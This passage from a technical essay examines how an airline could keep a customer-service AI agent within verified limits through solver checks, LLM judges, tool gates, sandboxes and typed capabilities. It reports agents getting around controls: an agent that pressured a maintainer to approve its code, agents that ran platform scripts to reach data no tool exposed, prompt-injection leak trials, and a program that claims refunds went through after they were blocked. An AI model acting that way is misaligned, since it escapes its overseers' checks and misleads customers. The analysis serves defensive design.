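If the airline sent 10,000 replies a day, 500 of them wrong, and the benchmark's rates carried over, the system would approve about 9 of the wrong replies and 1,400 of the 9,500 correct ones. The other 8,100 correct replies would have to be rewritten or sent to a clerk. Rewriting helps because the solver can return the rules or missing facts behind its verdict. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that the system itself judged valid from 9% to 46%.

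#### When the translation is wrong

The solver's proof covers only the formulas, so if a model translates a sentence wrongly, the sentence can be false even when the proof is valid. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrongly approved answers from 27 to 10 compared with using a single translation, but it also reduced correctly approved answers from 317 to 169. Agreement doesn't help when all three models misread a sentence in the same way.

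The rules can be mistranslated too. An and colleagues studied Ryanair's refund policy, which denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated and later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline denied boarding. The translation didn't treat these as exceptions, so it produced two rules that contradict each other for such a passenger. The solver flagged the contradiction, which led a person to the faulty rules. After several hours of such corrections, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 on 62 test cases, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of those cases were answers the system should have rejected, so zero wrong approvals is consistent with a true error rate as high as 15%.

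The rules have no variable for some facts. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which can pass if no variable records whether the note is fake. Similarly, the voucher reply would probably pass, because the rules do allow a voucher. The service only returns findings, so the airline's gate has to do the blocking.

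Other researchers check the translation itself. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. They treat agreement as evidence of a faithful translation, though a model can make the same mistake twice. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a formula only if it matches at least one admissible reading of the sentence, and can abstain. Its guarantee assumes that its linguistic analysis produces only admissible readings.

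Even a correct certificate of that kind does not ensure that the customer reads a message the way the checker did. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy does not make clear whether that includes passengers who flew anyway. A checker could certify a message on the reading that excludes them, while a customer who has already reached her destination relies on the reading that includes her.

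### A second model as judge

The airline could instead ask a second language model whether the reply is accurate. This judge returns a verdict or a score, which the airline can treat as an estimated probability. The judge provides no proof to inspect, and its estimate depends on the model used. In *The Harness Is the Model*, the more liberal of two judges found denied actions in 41.3% of the rule-breaking episodes, while both judges found them in 26.1%.

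On the benchmark used by An and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved 55% of the correct answers, and about one in 14 of its approvals was wrong. If these results are scaled to the same 10,000 replies, it would approve about 5,200 correct replies and 44 wrong ones. Its approvals are almost as reliable as the logic system's, and the airline gets nearly four times as many. The better choice depends on whether 35 more false replies a day are worse than 3,800 more reviews, which may differ between a company quoting loan terms and one confirming seat numbers.

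The solver has the advantage when several rules interact. In an example from the same paper, a park charges a low-season fee of $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, for a total of $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't afford it. But she can buy $15 of credit for $9. Using credit cuts her discount to 25%, but her total still falls to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct, while the solver found the cheaper route. Newer models may well get this example right, but the solver also provides figures that anyone can check.

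A judge can consider questions that a solver has no rule for, such as whether a message is pushy, but the airline has to ask them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a judge to find lies in customer-service conversations. The judge's instructions count an invented fee or technical limit as a false claim, but not steering, persistence or omission. Those exclusions are sensible for a study of lying, but a judge with these instructions would pass the voucher reply. If the airline adds omission to the instructions, the judge has to decide which omissions matter, and two careful people might disagree about that.

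### How much a message can change what people do

The remaining risk depends on how much text can persuade its reader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

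| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control (points) | The AI's further lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

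The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters they had coached fell from 4.1 points to zero. Length and rate are among the few properties of a message that a gate can enforce exactly, so limiting them may reduce pressure more than the simplicity of the limits suggests. The limits would still leave the AI as persuasive as a coached debater.

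Readers were also poor at detecting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the reader felt that the persuader had lied. The airline therefore can't count on customers to notice a false message and complain.

These experiments overstate the risk from an ordinary service agent in one respect, since the researchers instructed the models to persuade. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about politics, or giving away a pound they had just received. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. This fading does little to reduce the risk from a voucher offer, which the customer accepts the same afternoon.

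### Whether a guarantee can include messages

One reason to exclude free text from any guarantee is that it breaks premise 1, that every effect passes through a listed tool. If the agent can write to a clerk who can issue refunds, it may be able to get a refund through him, and the gate doesn't check what the agent tells him. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that pressured a software project's maintainer, without success, to approve its code during a security test in 2026. Human approval has the same weakness, because the approver also reads what the agent writes. Premise 3 fails too, because no condition on the call expresses "this message doesn't mislead its reader". Adding a 99.4% check doesn't extend the proof to messages.

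The opposing case is that nobody demands a proof from human staff, who also make careless promises. An and colleagues argue that a rejected reply is only deferred, since the system can revise it or pass it to a person, and that the approvals are reliable enough to reduce review. Air Canada's mistake cost it $812.02, which an airline can budget for. Templates prevent most of the errors an agent could make in its messages, and a clerk handles the rest.

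Each argument is right for some messages. The guarantee should cover templates whose slots are filled from the booking record, because a template's contract can cover everything it states about the customer's booking and money. It should not cover free text, even if a judge or a solver has approved it, and the airline should say so when it describes what the gate guarantees. The airline can use templates for anything that states what a customer is owed and allow short free-text replies for the rest, such as questions about luggage or airport lounges, where a mistake usually does less harm.

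When the agent asks a clerk for an exceptional refund, it should fill in a typed request with the booking number and the amount. The clerk should decide from the booking record before reading anything the agent has written in support of the request.

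## Tools that combine or run other tools

Each of the airline's five tools does one thing, so a gate that approves a call also approves its effect. Developers also build composite tools, in which one call runs several operations or lets the agent define them. With these tools, whether Premise 1 holds (every effect passes through a listed tool) depends on what happens inside the call.

| Kind of tool | Airline example | Does the gate see every effect? | What can the airline prove from the parts? |
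|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed macro | `cancel_and_refund(booking_id)` | It sees one call with known effects | A full contract |
| Multi-purpose tool | `manage_booking(action, ...)` | Yes, if its rules read every argument | A contract for each action |
| Tool that starts another agent | `delegate_claim(booking_id, task)` | Only if the other agent's calls pass the same checks | Invariants only |
| Tool that runs code | `run_program(code)` | Only if the program has no other way out | Invariants only |

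### Fixed macros

A macro always runs the same steps. Earlier, the gate let the customer cancel BK4471 and then blocked her refund because the fare was non-refundable. The airline could fix this with a macro, `cancel_and_refund`, that cancels the booking and pays back whatever is left of the price.

Its contract follows from the contracts of its steps. In Hoare logic, if {P} s {M} and {M} t {Q}, then {P} s; t {Q}. Here s is the cancellation, t is the refund and M is a condition that holds between them. Suppose a refund needs a cancelled booking, a refundable fare, a > 0 and R + a ≤ A, with the same symbols as before (A is the price paid, R the total refunded and a the new refund). The macro sets a = A − R, so R + a equals A and the limit always holds. The condition a > 0 becomes R < A. Cancelling changes only the booking's status, so the other conditions must hold before the macro starts:

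- P: the booking is active, the fare is refundable and R < A.
- Q: the booking is cancelled and R = A.

The gate checks that the fare is refundable before either step runs. If it isn't, the gate refuses the whole call and the customer keeps her flight. The agent could still get around this by calling `cancel_booking` directly, so that tool should require the customer's confirmation when there will be no refund.

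The proof assumes that both steps finish. One database transaction can change the status and record the refund together, so that a failure undoes both, and the payment can be made after the transaction commits. Rules that count refunds also need updating. A daily cap that adds up `issue_refund` calls misses the money paid by the macro, so it needs to read the total from the payment records instead.

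### One tool with an action field

Developers sometimes merge several tools to shorten the catalogue. The airline could offer `manage_booking(action, booking_id, amount_cents, reason, new_date)`, where `action` is `view`, `cancel`, `refund` or `change_date`. The last three arguments must be optional, because no action needs all of them. The schema then accepts 32 combinations of action and optional arguments, while four separate tools would accept only four.

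Some of the extra combinations are dangerous. Suppose the airline has already refunded $120 on BK4471, and the agent calls `refund` without an amount. If the server fills in the full price, it refunds another $300, and the gate cannot check that against the limit because the call contained no amount. The agent might also call `cancel` with `amount_cents` set to 30000. The gate applies its cancellation rules, but a server that acts on every field it receives also refunds $300.

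Merging tools also breaks rules based on the tool's name. The airline could let `get_booking` run freely and ask the customer to confirm `cancel_booking`, but `manage_booking` needs one setting for both. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to carry a label marking it as read-only or destructive (*What is MCP?*). A merged tool gets one label, so either viewing a booking triggers a warning or cancelling one doesn't.

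Anthropic rejects directory submissions in which one tool both reads and changes data through a `method` parameter. It asks developers to put reading and writing in separate tools and, ideally, to split the writing tools by type of action. Similarly, in Anthropic's own computer and browser toolsets, Claude calls each operation by its own name, with no action field, according to the company's *Tool reference*.

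An airline that has to keep the merged tool can restore most of the guarantees with `anyOf`. Each action gets its own branch, which requires that action's arguments and forbids all others. Claude's API doesn't accept `anyOf` at the top level of a tool's schema, so the branches have to go inside a field. The gate can then apply the precondition for whichever action the call names.

### Tools that start another agent

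An agent without `issue_refund` in its catalogue can still cause refunds if it can start an agent that has it. For example, `delegate_claim` might start a second agent that reads a customer's letters and settles a claim for lost luggage. The gate on the first agent receives only a booking number and a sentence describing the task, so it can't check the refunds that the second agent issues.

The refund invariant still holds if the second agent's calls pass through the same gate, because the proof covers any sequence of calls, whoever makes them. The airline can't derive a useful postcondition in the same way. It can promise that the claim won't cause an overpayment, but not that the second agent will settle it correctly.

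Rules that depend on earlier actions are easier to break when several agents split the work. A monitor might block all messages after an agent opens a medical file. If one agent opens the file and another writes to the customer, separate monitors would each record an allowed sequence, so the agents need to share one trace. Spending caps have the same problem. If each agent may pay a customer $50 in goodwill, ten agents can pay $500, so the cap should limit the total per customer. Provenance labels can also be lost when one agent passes data to another, as in the Slack summary that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested.

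### Programs that call tools

With programmatic tool calling, the agent writes a program that calls typed tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes these steps:

1. The developer adds a code execution tool and marks each tool that programs may call with `"allowed_callers": ["code_execution_20260120"]`. Without this field, a tool is for direct calls only.
2. Claude writes a Python program in which each marked tool appears as a function. The program runs in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers.
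3. When the program calls one of these functions, it pauses, and the API sends the developer's software a typed request.
4. The developer's software runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues.
5. When the program ends, only its final output goes to the model.

Suppose the customer asks for refunds on two cancelled bookings. Claude could write:

```python
for booking_id in ["BK4471", "BK5120"]:
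    booking = json.loads(await get_booking({"booking_id": booking_id}))
    if booking["status"] == "cancelled":
        await issue_refund({"booking_id": booking_id,
                            "amount_cents": booking["paid_cents"],
                            "reason": "other"})
```

When the program reaches the first refund, the airline receives this request:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
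  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "booking_id": "BK4471", "amount_cents": 30000, "reason": "other" },
  "caller": { "type": "code_execution_20260120", "tool_id": "srvtoolu_07" }
}
```

The `caller` field identifies the code run that made the request. Everything else looks like a direct call, so the gate can apply its usual rules. If the airline has already refunded $120 on BK4471, the gate blocks this call and returns an error, which the program has to handle.

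The program can change a booking or move money only by making calls, and the gate checks each call, so the gate never has to analyse the program. The proof of the refund invariant applies unchanged. To prove that a program will finish the job, the airline would need a restricted language like those of Soteria and CaMeLoT.

Unlike direct calls, programmatic calls don't support strict mode, so the gate has to validate every argument itself. Developers also can't switch off parallel calls for them, and a program can start 20 refunds at once, so the database lock is essential. Anthropic describes `allowed_callers` as guiding Claude, so if some tools must never run from a program, the gate should also check the `caller` field.

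Slow tools create another risk. If a tool doesn't return a result within about four minutes, the program gets a timeout error, and Claude typically tries the call again. A $150 refund on a $300 booking could then go out twice without exceeding the limit. The airline should refuse a repeated refund until it knows whether the first went through.

The program also receives errors before the model does. If the program ignores a blocked refund and prints "Both refunds are on their way", the model may repeat this to the customer. A message template that reads the amount from the booking record avoids this false claim.

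Developers accept these complications mainly to save tokens. In Anthropic's example, checking the travel budgets of 20 employees returns more than 2,000 expense lines, but the model needs only the names of the two or three people who overspent. On an internal benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks with only one or two calls per turn, programmatic calling cost about 8% more. The airline would therefore probably save little on ordinary conversations.

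### What else the program can reach

The gate can protect the airline only if the program has no other route to the bookings or the money. The program must have no open network connection, no access to the airline's files and no credentials such as a database password. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* states that the container has no internet access and can reach only files in its own workspace. The program can run shell commands there, but they can't reach the airline's systems.

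The container can keep files and variables between requests, though. If the airline reused one container for two customers, a program run for the second could read data left over from the first. Each conversation should therefore have its own container.

Anthropic also describes a simpler design, in which the developer's own application runs the code in the environment where the tool functions are defined. Anthropic warns that this runs untrusted code outside a sandbox. If the airline did this, a program could read the database password and issue a refund directly, or overwrite the gate's code in memory, which would break Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

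The name "programmatic tool calling" doesn't show which design a product uses. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for Python scripts that run through a shell on the same machine as the agent. That was safe in the paper's benchmark because the functions only returned their arguments. If the functions issued real refunds, the same design would need separate isolation.

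A plain shell gives the agent whatever files, network access and credentials its account has, and the gate receives only a command string. A sandbox can narrow that access, but Anthropic explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and network. An agent with network access can send out any secret it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can find a way out of the sandbox. Even a good sandbox doesn't check individual effects, so an agent that can connect to the payment server and has credentials for it can request a refund of any size.

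| Environment | What the code can reach directly | What the airline's gate receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shell on the airline's server | Files, network and credentials | A command string |
| Shell in a sandbox | Permitted folders and hosts | A command string |
| Anthropic's container | Its own workspace | Each tool call |
| OpenAI's runtime | Nothing outside the runtime | Each tool call |
| Cloudflare's Code Mode in the airline's agent | Nothing outside the sandbox, by default | Each tool call |
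| Cloudflare's own API server | Cloudflare's API, within the user's permissions | A program string |

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a JavaScript runtime with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs, but a developer can make a shell callable from the JavaScript, which brings back the problems of a shell. OpenAI recommends direct calls for writes and for actions that need approval. The refund invariant holds either way, but a direct call lets the model see the result of one refund before it requests the next.

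### Cloudflare's Code Mode

Code Mode gives the model a single tool that runs JavaScript in a sandbox, where each outside service appears as an object with typed methods. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that general network functions fail in the sandbox and that the supervising software holds the access keys, so the program has no key to leak. They prefer this to filtering network traffic because a filter often can't distinguish the requests a service legitimately needs.

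Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes how the software intercepts each call before it runs, and how a person can approve one. Suppose refunds over $200 need a clerk's approval:

1. The program reads the booking and then requests a $300 refund.
2. The software records the request and stops the program. The clerk sees the method and its arguments.
3. After approval, the software runs the program again from the start. Calls that already ran return their recorded results, and the refund now executes.

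The clerk can take a day to answer because nothing has to keep running in the meantime. But the second run uses the booking details that the first run recorded. If another agent refunded $200 overnight, those details won't include it, so the gate has to check the limit again when the pending refund executes. The program also has to make the same calls in the same order with the same arguments as in the first run, or the second run ends with an error.

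Code Mode can also roll back a run by undoing its calls from last to first, but only where the developer has written a way to undo them. Cloudflare warns that this differs from a database transaction, because other systems may change in the meantime. For example, an airline can't restore a cancelled booking if it has sold the seat.

An application can save a program as a reusable snippet after someone reviews it. The snippet works like a macro, but the software still logs and checks every call inside it. The reviewer should check whether the original run succeeded, because Code Mode also accepts failed runs as snippets.

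Cloudflare applies the same idea differently in its own MCP server. *Code Mode* (Carey) describes two tools, `search` and `execute`, that each take one string of code. Together they cover more than 2,500 API operations in about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if each operation had its own tool. A company that connects its agent to this server can put a gate in front of `execute`, but the gate receives only a program. The permissions the user chose limit what the program can do, and Cloudflare has to enforce them. A permission to edit firewall rules would allow both tightening the rules and deleting them.

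### Permissions in the type system

These environments give a whole program one set of tools. If a program can read a medical note and send messages, it can send the note. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting each part of a program to the permissions passed to it. The paper's system, TACIT, requires the agent to write Scala 3, a language whose compiler can track capabilities, which are values that grant access to something, such as a folder or a network host.

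The type of a function lists the capabilities it uses. `String -> Int` uses none, while `String ->{log} Int` can use a log file. TACIT wraps confidential data in a type called `Classified`, whose `map` method accepts only functions that use no capabilities:

```scala
val note = readClassified("medical_note.txt")
note.map(text => text.length)              // compiles
note.map(text => { log.write(text); 0 })   // does not compile
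```

In TACIT, a program can compute the length of a wrapped note, and a separate trusted model can summarise it, but both results stay wrapped. If the program prints a wrapped value, the agent sees only asterisks, while the user sees the content on her own screen. The compiler rejects code that tries to keep access to a folder beyond the block that requested it. TACIT also bans language features, such as unchecked type conversions, that would let programs hide what they use.

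Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model on a software project containing secrets. In 120 trials, they combined an ordinary task with an injected attack, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. With the secrets wrapped, neither model leaked any. Without wrapping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The design should prevent such leaks, so the result with wrapping mainly shows that these attacks exposed no hole in the implementation. On AgentDojo's own tasks, TACIT blocked every injected attack but one.

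On simulated airline and retail tasks, agents writing Scala succeeded about as often as they did with ordinary tool calls. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed another attempt, usually only one. The shared part of the system takes about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each set of tools needs a few hundred more.

The types control which operations a program can use, but not whether the values are right, so the airline still needs its gate. They also don't prevent leaks through timing. The compiler can't check what an external command does, so TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands.

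Odersky and colleagues expect the same method to work for agents that start other agents, but they haven't yet tested it with several agents. The first agent would pass on some of its own capabilities, and the compiler would reject any code from the second that needed more.

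## What a fixed catalogue costs: typed calls compared with code

Premise 5, that the catalogue is enough for the work, can fail in two ways. Some requests, such as correcting the misspelled name on a ticket, can't be completed with any sequence of the airline's calls. Others can be completed but take many calls. Suppose a company's travel manager asks how much the airline has refunded on his 20 bookings. The agent can call `get_booking` 20 times and add up the results, but it may skip a booking or add wrongly, and every call takes time and costs money.

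A catalogue's coverage is the share of wanted tasks that its tools can express. The name correction lowers coverage, but the refund total does not. If coverage is c and the agent completes a share s of the expressible tasks, it completes c × s of all wanted tasks. At 60% coverage, an agent that completes 90% of the expressible tasks completes 54% overall, and a better model can add at most 6 percentage points.

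### Code against typed calls

Most published comparisons give two agents the same tools and change only how the model calls them, so they measure s and not coverage. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential example, introduced CodeAct, in which every action is a Python program. The researchers tested 17 models on 82 tasks that needed several tools, with at most ten turns per task. Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the models. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 52.4% with JSON, a difference of 18 tasks, and it needed 5.5 turns on average instead of 7.6. Claude Instant did worse with code, solving 20.7% of the tasks compared with 31.7% with JSON. The eight open models solved at most 16% in any format.

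Results were more even by August 2026. Patel and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers gave 14 models 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark that scores whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 models. Switching from JSON to code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 72.2% to 82.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 81.9% to 55.0%. GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break, so Python rejected their longer scripts. Over all 14 models, code averaged 77.0% and JSON 78.6%. Without the three models that had this fault, code averaged 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

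Part of Sol's gain comes from its weak score with JSON, since the much older GPT-4o did almost as well with JSON as Sol did with code. Each score has a 95% interval of about 4 to 5 points on either side, which covers the gain for most of the models that improved, but not for Sol.

This test's functions only returned their arguments, so its chains of calls had no real intermediate results. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The script called the first function, calculated the circumference itself and passed it to the second. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2% on 52 such chains. This gain may not carry over to chains in which the next step needs a real result, since an airline's agent can't work out the price of BK4471 from general knowledge.

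The clearest difference between typed calls and code appeared when a model had to request many things at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 listed every call when a task needed up to 70, but did so in only 75% of tests with 72 calls and in none with 100. With a script, it managed 100 every time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 in either format, so only some models have this limit with typed calls.

#### Results the script can read

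*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested whole tasks instead of single answers. The study simulated a company with 42 tools for work such as billing, support and deployments, and checked the state of the company's systems after each run. In code mode, the agent searched for tools and then wrote a script that called them. The comparison used 119 tasks and three open models, and Rai fixed the analysis in advance.

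| Model | Success, plain calls | Success, code mode | Code mode without result descriptions | Tokens per task, plain calls | Tokens per task, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code mode cut token use by 70% to 90%. It also clearly raised success for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's gain of 2.5 points is within the margin of error.

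The fourth column shows how much code depends on declared types. In the main runs, each function came with a note on what it returns, such as a list of invoices with certain fields. When Rai removed these notes, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with plain calls. When a model writes a script, as with a CaMeL plan, it has to pick out the right field before it has seen any result. Rai wrote the notes by hand and didn't test the result schemas that MCP servers can supply.

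The study's evidence is narrow. The 119 tasks came from 21 templates, the models were compressed versions with reasoning switched off, and the simulated tools replied instantly.

### What the robot programs did

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of code by giving two agents the same primitives, such as moving an arm, closing a gripper or locating an object. One agent requested them as tool calls, and the other called them from Python programs. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control simulated robots in 700 tasks. Code raised success from 63.1% to 71.7%. On the tasks that both agents solved, it cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7, input tokens from 788,000 to 276,000 and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

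Much of the saving came from combining several steps into one model call. In one task, the tool-calling agent needed four model calls to make the robot set down a bowl. The code-writing agent wrote one program that lowered the arm, opened the gripper and requested a camera image only if the task was still unfinished.

The same program also calculated the height of the bowl's base from a map of the scene, because no primitive returns it. In another task both agents dropped a moka pot. The agent with code fitted a plane to the lid to work out how the pot was lying, turned it upright and set it on the burner.

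The code agent solved 96 tasks that the tool-calling agent did not, and the tool-calling agent solved 36 that the code agent did not. In 52 of the 96, the tool-calling agent had used up its allowance of 40 or 100 model calls, so a larger allowance might have closed part of the gap. In some of the others, the outcomes differed only because a learned skill, a neural network trained to carry out a movement, worked in one run and failed in the other.

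### Where the tokens go

Typed calls made one at a time are expensive because the model rereads the whole record at every step. Let d be the number of tokens in the instructions and tool definitions, and r the number in each result. For n calls in sequence followed by an answer, the model reads

(n + 1) × d + r × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, not counting the calls themselves. For the travel manager's 20 bookings, with d = 3,000 and r = 500, that is 63,000 + 105,000 = 168,000 tokens. A program that makes the 20 calls and prints the total needs two readings of the instructions plus a few hundred tokens, or about 6,500.

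The agent could also avoid the growth by requesting all 20 bookings in one turn, and the model would then read 2 × 3,000 + 20 × 500 = 16,000 tokens. The model would still have to add 20 numbers without a calculator. Requesting everything at once works here because no lookup depends on another, so it wouldn't help a robot that can't plan its second movement until it knows how the first one ended.

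Tool definitions make up a large part of the total token count. In Rai's study, using a small model to pick the relevant tools in advance, while keeping ordinary JSON calls, achieved 52% to 58% of code mode's token saving. Code also reduces cost less than it reduces token count, because providers charge less for text they have already processed. In the robot study, code reduced tokens by a factor of 2.9 but cost by a factor of only 2.2.

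Anthropic reports that programmatic calling reduced average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297, or by 37%. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. The company was evaluating its own feature and does not give the number of tasks. It recommends direct calls for single requests, short lookups and tasks in which the model should reason about every intermediate result.

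Code can also cost more on small jobs, as Anthropic found on τ²-bench. In their tests of chained calls, Patel and colleagues found that scripts used 1.5 times as many input tokens as JSON calls, because the instructions for writing scripts are longer. For parallel requests, code began to use fewer tokens than JSON at about 26 calls. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

### Which gains need unrestricted code

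The loops, branches and sums that produced these savings don't need access to the network, files or other programs. If a program can affect the outside world only by calling typed tools, the gate still checks every call, as with Anthropic's programmatic calling. The robot software already had a simple check of this kind. Before each primitive that moved the robot, it ended the program if the task was complete.

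Such a program computes the refund total more efficiently and reliably, but it can't correct a name, because it still has only the five tools. Similarly, the robot that righted the moka pot used movements that the tool-calling agent could have requested if it had found the right numbers.

Odersky and colleagues applied this restriction to their Scala agents, with each tool as a typed method. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with ten runs per task, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls. MiniMax M2.5, for example, rose from 58.4% to 61.0% on the airline tasks. They attribute the gains to the typed results and the compiler's error messages.

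The same model did slightly worse at repairing software with the typed methods, resolving 41.7% of 300 reported bugs compared with 43.3% with its usual tools. Odersky and colleagues think that programming relies more on shell habits, which is plausible, but a difference of five bugs could also be chance.

A gate that blocks calls can reduce some of these gains, as Soteria's rules did on Toolathlon. But the evidence so far suggests that a customer-service agent loses little when its code can call only typed tools.

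### Counting what the tools cannot do

Restricted code leaves coverage where it was, and coverage can be a much bigger problem. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, counted the tasks that a fixed catalogue rules out. They work at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments, and they tested agents on 729 tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for business records. One agent used the tools of a publicly available MCP server for each platform. Another had a terminal and wrote its own requests to the platform. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

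| Platform | Tools | Tasks | Tasks the tools could express | Success with the tools | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 330 | 120 (36%) | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab | 81 | 192 | 127 (66%) | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 207 | 197 (95%) | 55.6% | 67.6% |

The number of tools is a poor guide to coverage. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools but none for ordering from the company's catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or working on hardware records. ERPNext's seven tools create, read and update any type of record, and the only tasks they ruled out were ten deletions.

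Over all 729 tasks, the terminal agent completed 290 more than the agent with tools. On the 444 tasks that the tools could express, it completed 94 more. The other 196, about two thirds of the gap, come from tasks for which no tool existed. For the other three models in the study, that share is between 67% and 73%.

Missing tools probably account for more than that. The researchers counted a task as expressible if a tool existed for that type of operation, but a tool for creating incident reports might accept only a few of the platform's fields. A task that needs one of the other fields counts as expressible but can't succeed. The airline's `issue_refund` has the same limitation when a customer wants a voucher, because it has no argument for the form of payment.

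These numbers don't show how much coverage is typically lost with typed tools. The researchers deliberately used existing servers unchanged, and a company that writes tools for its own work would cover more of it. The ServiceNow and GitLab tasks come from benchmarks for agents that use a web browser, and 40 of them require values from dashboard charts. An airline would want different tasks done, and coverage depends on the tasks as much as on the catalogue.

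#### One generic tool

Bechard and colleagues then replaced the catalogue with one tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which sends any request to the platform and adds the login details. The agent had no terminal or files. With Sonnet 4.6 it completed 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each, compared with 72.7% at $0.56 each for the terminal agent. With Opus 4.6 it completed 79.2%, compared with 78.7% for the terminal agent. Almost all of the terminal's advantage therefore came from unrestricted access to the platform rather than the ability to run programs.

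This helps the gate, which can parse a method, a path and a body much more easily than a shell command. But the gate needs a rule for every path that matters. If it blocks paths without a rule, the permitted paths form a new catalogue, which raises the same question about coverage. If it allows them, the agent can change anything the rules don't cover.

As a middle course, the airline could define a single tool, `update_booking(booking_id, field, value)`, for many tasks, such as correcting a name, a phone number or a meal request. Like `change_fare`, this tool could break the refund invariant unless the airline limits it to a list of permitted fields. Adding a field to that list is less work than writing a new tool.

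Bechard and colleagues suggest controlling agents outside the tool list instead, by giving the agent an account with limited permissions and sending its requests through a proxy that filters and logs them. They didn't test this against attacks. The airline would still need to put its refund rule in the proxy, which would then decide which refunds to allow.

#### Taking tools away

Si and colleagues also removed the learned skills from both robot agents and repeated the 700 tasks. Pooled over the four groups of tasks, success fell from 63.1% to 43.7% with tool calls and from 71.7% to 60.6% with code. Programs could rebuild part of what the skills had done from simpler movements. On one benchmark, however, code lost more than tool calls did (13.5 points against 10.0). On another, the tool-calling agent's large loss was partly due to its written guides, and it did far better without them.

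### When no tool fits

A missing tool can lead an agent to misuse the tools it has. In Bechard and colleagues' example, the agent had to order an iPad. It found the item but had no tool for ordering, so it created a support ticket instead, and the task failed. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent created a script on the platform and ran it there to reach data that no tool exposed. The catalogue looked too narrow for the work, but it contained a way to run arbitrary code, so it failed premise 1 as well as premise 5.

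Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents notice that a tool is missing. They built impossible tasks from 2,327 possible ones:

1. Three models attempted each task with all the tools, and the researchers kept the successful runs.
2. They listed the tools that appeared in every successful run.
3. They removed those tools and gave the task to the agent under test.

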